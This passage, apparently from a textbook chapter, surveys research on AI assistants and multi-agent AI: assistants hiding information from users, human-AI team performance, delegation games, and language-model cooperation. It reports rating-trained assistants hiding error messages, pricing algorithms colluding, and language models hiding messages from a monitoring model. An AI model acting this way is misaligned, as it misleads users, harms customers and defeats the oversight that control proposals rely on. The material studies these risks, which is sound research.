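- manual: 0.5 × 0.731 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.999 × 7 = 3.86

The benefit is tiny, and it depends on the assumption that people get careless when they learn the stakes are low. Emmons and colleagues did not test this assumption on people.

In simulations, a person picked one of five products. Each product had one quality that the person could see and another that the assistant might be able to see, and the assistant could hide products. When the assistant had no private information, hiding products only did harm, but the more it knew, the more products it was worth hiding. When the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding all but one product, which amounts to choosing for the person.

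### Does the assistant have to hide anything?

Stuart Russell, who helped develop assistance games, co-wrote the paper, which contains most of the replies a defender would want to make.

An assistant that shares the person's payoff often has good reason to reveal bad news. Suppose it installs software on a distant machine, and the installation works half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a log, running the experiment has an expected value of −0.5, so the person should not run it and gets 0. If the assistant turns on the machine's log, the person can check it and run the experiment only if the installation worked, for an expected value of 0.5. The assistant should therefore turn on the log, even though this exposes its failures. By contrast, earlier work cited by Emmons and colleagues found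 that assistants trained to earn good ratings from people can have a reason to hide error messages. Emmons and colleagues also prove that if the assistant has no private information, at least one of the best joint policies involves no hiding.

Defenders can also argue that hiding information need not leave the person less informed if they know the assistant's policy. Someone who knows that the assistant removes exactly the versions of CUDA that don't work learns more from the short list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always a best joint policy that, taken as a whole, doesn't make the person less informed. This fits the earlier result that more information never harms agents who share a goal. A person who knows the policy can form accurate probabilities even when the assistant hides things, which is why the paper uses the term "interference" instead of "deception".

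Both points are correct, but few people know their assistant's policy. To someone who doesn't, the short list simply looks like a complete list.

The most practical reply is to let the user and the assistant talk. If they can exchange unlimited messages without spending time or effort, the assistant never needs to hide anything. Emmons and colleagues concede that reading messages takes time and that people and assistants sometimes misunderstand each other. Asking about graphics chips before every job, for example, would be tiresome. They suggest that assistants could tell users when they are withholding something and let users override the decision. This would also help users tell a helpful omission from a harmful one, which is otherwise difficult.

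### Do people and AI systems perform better together?

A joint system never has to do worse than its better member would do alone, because it can always ignore the other member. We can therefore check whether a person and an AI system work together as well as a single competent agent would, and on average they don't.

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured performance differences in Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. People with AI help scored 0.64 higher than people working alone, but 0.23 lower than the person or the AI alone, whichever did better. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, that shortfall would be 2.3 points.

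When the person was better alone, the combination outperformed both by 0.46, but when the AI was better alone, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54. One experiment produced both patterns using the same design. The last column of the table shows what each pair could have achieved if their mistakes had been independent and they had always known which of them was right.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Always trusting the right one |
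|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 88% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 95% |

The person made the final decision in more than 95% of the human-AI combinations that Vaccaro and colleagues studied. The researchers suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. With the hotel reviews, the pair would have done better if the person had always accepted the AI's answer.

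All of these experiments predate current AI systems, and few of them used generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, therefore built an analysis that covers only generative AI and updates itself. AI agents find the papers and extract the results, and the researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage. By October 2026, the analysis included 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI help did better than people working alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people with AI help did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, by 0.35.

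More capable AI has therefore not obviously closed the gap, though the margins of error are too wide to show that it has grown. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to publish, so many of the AI systems in it are probably well behind the best available now. If AI systems increasingly outperform people at a task, the 2024 results suggest that adding a person will increasingly make the outcome worse, at least when the person makes every final decision.

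Combinations of a person and an AI did better when each handled different parts of the task. Analysing the two as one system would also lead to dividing the work, but the experiments that divided it may have differed in other ways, so we can't be sure that the division caused the improvement.

Some pairs do perform better than either member alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), an ordering algorithm advised a person, a language model, or a language model that then advised a person. Averaged over three scenarios, the person with both kinds of help scored 0.534, about 10% more than the better of the other two arrangements, which scored 0.484. Because results vary so much, an analyst should treat the joint system's score as the most that a person and an assistant could achieve, and test the particular pair before predicting that they will achieve it.

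### When each assistant acts for a different person

When two people each send an AI agent to act for them, an analyst has four payoffs to consider, because each agent may want something different from the person it represents. In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) call the people *principals* and distinguish failures of control, in which an agent doesn't do what its principal wants, from failures of cooperation, in which the agents work badly with each other.

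In one example, two self-driving cars each take either the autobahn or a road along the beach. Either road is worse for a car if the other car takes it too.

| Car 1, car 2 | Cars' payoffs | Passengers' payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Autobahn, autobahn | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Autobahn, beach | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
| Beach, autobahn | 2, 6 | 4, 6 |
| Beach, beach | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

Each car does better on the autobahn whatever the other does, so both take it, and the passengers get 2 and 3. But both passengers would most like car 1 to take the beach road and car 2 to take the autobahn. An analyst who looked only at what the passengers have in common would predict this outcome and be wrong, because the cars make the decisions.

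To measure how well a car is aligned with its passenger, Sourbut and colleagues first put both sets of payoffs on the same scale. In this example, we can subtract the midpoint of each set and divide by the largest remaining value, so that all payoffs run from −1 to 1. In the order of the table, this gives

- car 1: 0, 1, −1/3, −1
- passenger 1: −1, 0, 1, 0

The largest difference is 4/3, in the third outcome. Alignment is 1 minus half of this, or 1/3. For car 2 and its passenger the largest difference is only 1/3, so their alignment is 5/6. (This is a simplified version of the measure. The general one uses a different way of measuring distance, so that only exactly opposite preferences score 0.)

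*Collective alignment* measures how much the agents agree with each other. We average the two cars' rescaled payoffs, which gives 0, 1/3, 1/3 and −1, and compare each car with this average. The largest difference is 2/3 for both cars, so their collective alignment is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. The same calculation for the passengers, giving more weight to the passenger whose payoffs vary more, gives 5/8. The cars therefore disagree with each other more than their passengers do, so much of the conflict on the road comes from the cars' design.

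The other two measures describe how well the agents play. *Individual capability* is how close an agent comes to playing its best response to the other agent. *Collective capability* is how much of the gap between the total payoff in the worst equilibrium and the highest possible total the agents close. The cars' payoffs add up to 6 in the only equilibrium, and the highest possible total is 8. If the cars reach 7, their collective capability is 0.5.

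High scores for the cars may not help the passengers. The cars can reach a total of 7 if car 1 always takes the autobahn and car 2 tosses a coin to choose its road. The passengers then get a total of 5.5 out of a possible 10. The cars can also reach 7 if car 1 always takes the beach road and car 2 takes the autobahn seven times in eight, and the passengers then get 9.125.

If one company takes over both cars and runs them as a joint system, it can raise the cars' total to 8 by sending either car to the beach and the other to the autobahn. The passengers get 10 if it picks the right car for the beach and 6 if it picks the wrong one. Nothing in the cars' payoffs favours either choice, and merging the cars does not bring those payoffs closer to the passengers'. If the cars instead stay separate but each adopts its own passenger's payoffs, car 1 never does worse by taking the beach road and car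 2 never does worse by taking the autobahn, so the passengers are likely to get 10 without any cooperation between the cars.

In other games, principals can do badly even when they control their agents. If the principals face a Prisoner's Dilemma, two perfectly loyal agents will both defect. Sourbut and colleagues also show that agents who are perfectly aligned with their principals and cooperate perfectly can still fail to maximise the principals' total payoff, because the agents' payoffs may give one principal more weight than another. In their simulations of small random games, raising any of the four measures helped the principals, but better alignment helped more than better capabilities.

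### Coordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* sorts failures of AI groups by what the agents want and whether we want them to cooperate. An analyst needs a different model for each kind of failure.

The report uses the term *miscoordination* for cases where agents share a goal but fail to reach it. In one test, two language models controlled cars that had to make way for an emergency vehicle. Two untrained copies failed in 2 of 40 simulations. The researchers then trained one model on American rules, which tell drivers to pull over to the right, and the other on Indian rules, which tell them to pull over to the left. This pair failed in 31 of 40 simulations. Treating the cars as one system with the goal of clearing the road correctly describes what they should do, but to predict the failures we need to know what each model learned separately.

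*Conflict* occurs when agents with partly different goals miss an outcome that would be better for all of them. In a benchmark called GovSim, groups of language models shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the best of 15 models kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. When one agent took too much, the others often responded by taking more. An analysis of only their shared goal of preserving the resource would have missed this response.

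Merging the agents could prevent such a collapse, but someone has to be able to do it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three situations. If one organisation runs all the agents, it can change any of them. If several organisations use a shared platform with agreed rules, none of them can control the whole system, and their different incentives create new ways for it to fail. On the open internet, there may be no central authority at all. Someone could impose the joint system as a plan in the first situation, but in the other two it is mostly a standard for judging the result.

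*Collusion* is cooperation that we don't want. The agents may behave very much like a joint system, but in a way that harms everyone else. When petrol stations in Germany began to use pricing algorithms in 2017, their margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* treats this as strong evidence that the algorithms had learned to collude.

Suppose two petrol stations each sell 1,000 litres a day at a margin of €0.10 a litre and earn €100. If both raise the margin by 28% and lose 5% of their sales, each earns 950 × €0.128 = €121.60. An analyst who looked only at the stations' shared goals would recommend the change, because their average payoff rises by €21.60. But a model of the two stations leaves out the losses to their customers. Each station's remaining customers pay 950 × €0.028 = €26.60 more, and others go without petrol.

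Collusion can also be hard to see. The same report describes a test in which language models tried to hide messages in ordinary text while another model watched for them. Without any special training, GPT-4 succeeded 26% of the time and GPT-3.5 18%. This matters for safety because several proposals for controlling advanced AI rely on one system to check another and assume that the two won't discover a shared goal.

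### Telling language models that they are alike

Two AI agents often run on the same model, or on models trained on much of the same data. If they are similar enough, each may have reason to expect the other to choose as it does. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested whether this leads language models to cooperate. Before a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, they told each of nine models how similar it was to the other player, on a scale from 0% to 100%.

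When the instructions didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. When the instructions included a similarity score, six of the nine models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. Of the other three, GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level, GPT-4o chose more or less at random, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but never at 100%.

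The models' written reasoning helps to explain this. Many treated the score as the probability, b, that the other player would make the same choice as the agent. Most of these models assumed that the other player would otherwise defect. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier, cooperating is then worth 3b and defecting is worth 1, so the agent should cooperate when b is above 1/3. A few models assumed that the other player would otherwise choose the opposite of whatever the agent chose. Cooperating is still worth 3b, but defecting is worth b + 5(1 − b), so the agent should cooperate only when b is above 5/7, or about 71%.

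Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. According to *evidential decision theory*, an agent should cooperate if its cooperation is good evidence that the other will cooperate. According to *causal decision theory*, it should defect, because its choice doesn't cause the other's and defecting gives it a better outcome whatever the other does. GPT 5.4 mini's reasoning tended to follow causal decision theory. Kundu and colleagues don't try to settle the dispute.

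One theory uses similarity to link the case of two separate agents to that of a joint system. An agent that considers changing its strategy expects the other to make the same change with probability b. At b = 0, this gives the ordinary Nash equilibrium. At b = 1, both agents must choose the strategy that is best for the pair when both use it. Between these values, the most an agent can lose relative to that best result shrinks as b rises. If b is 95%, each of two agents falls short of it by at most 5% of its payoff range. With five agents, the limit rises to 1 − 0.95^4, or about 19%. Language models also had much more difficulty cooperating in a game with more than two players.

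Two agents that are exactly alike still don't form a joint system when they need to do different things, as the two radio devices do in a busy hour.

The models failed to behave as a unit in other ways. A single agent should respond to changes in its payoffs but not in wording. The models adjusted to new payoffs roughly as the theory predicts, but some cooperated much less when the instructions described how different the players were instead of how similar. In their reasoning, they mostly aimed for their own highest payoff and rarely mentioned the total for both players.

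The models were also poor judges of what the score meant. Kundu and colleagues told five of them that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which makes it worthless as evidence. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 largely ignored it, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%. Real scores had a similar problem, since they varied with the method of measurement even though the models were equally similar. When the researchers measured how often models gave the same answers to very hard exam questions, the scores were low and the models almost always defected. When they read each other's answers and reasoning and judged the similarity themselves, the scores were high and the models achieved about 60% of the possible gain from cooperating.

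Anyone who can supply a convincing similarity score can therefore make some language models cooperate, whether or not the models have good reason to. Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents could also use the signal to collude against their users or other people. For example, if two petrol stations' pricing agents run on the same model, the stations would only need to tell the agents this to get them to collude on prices.
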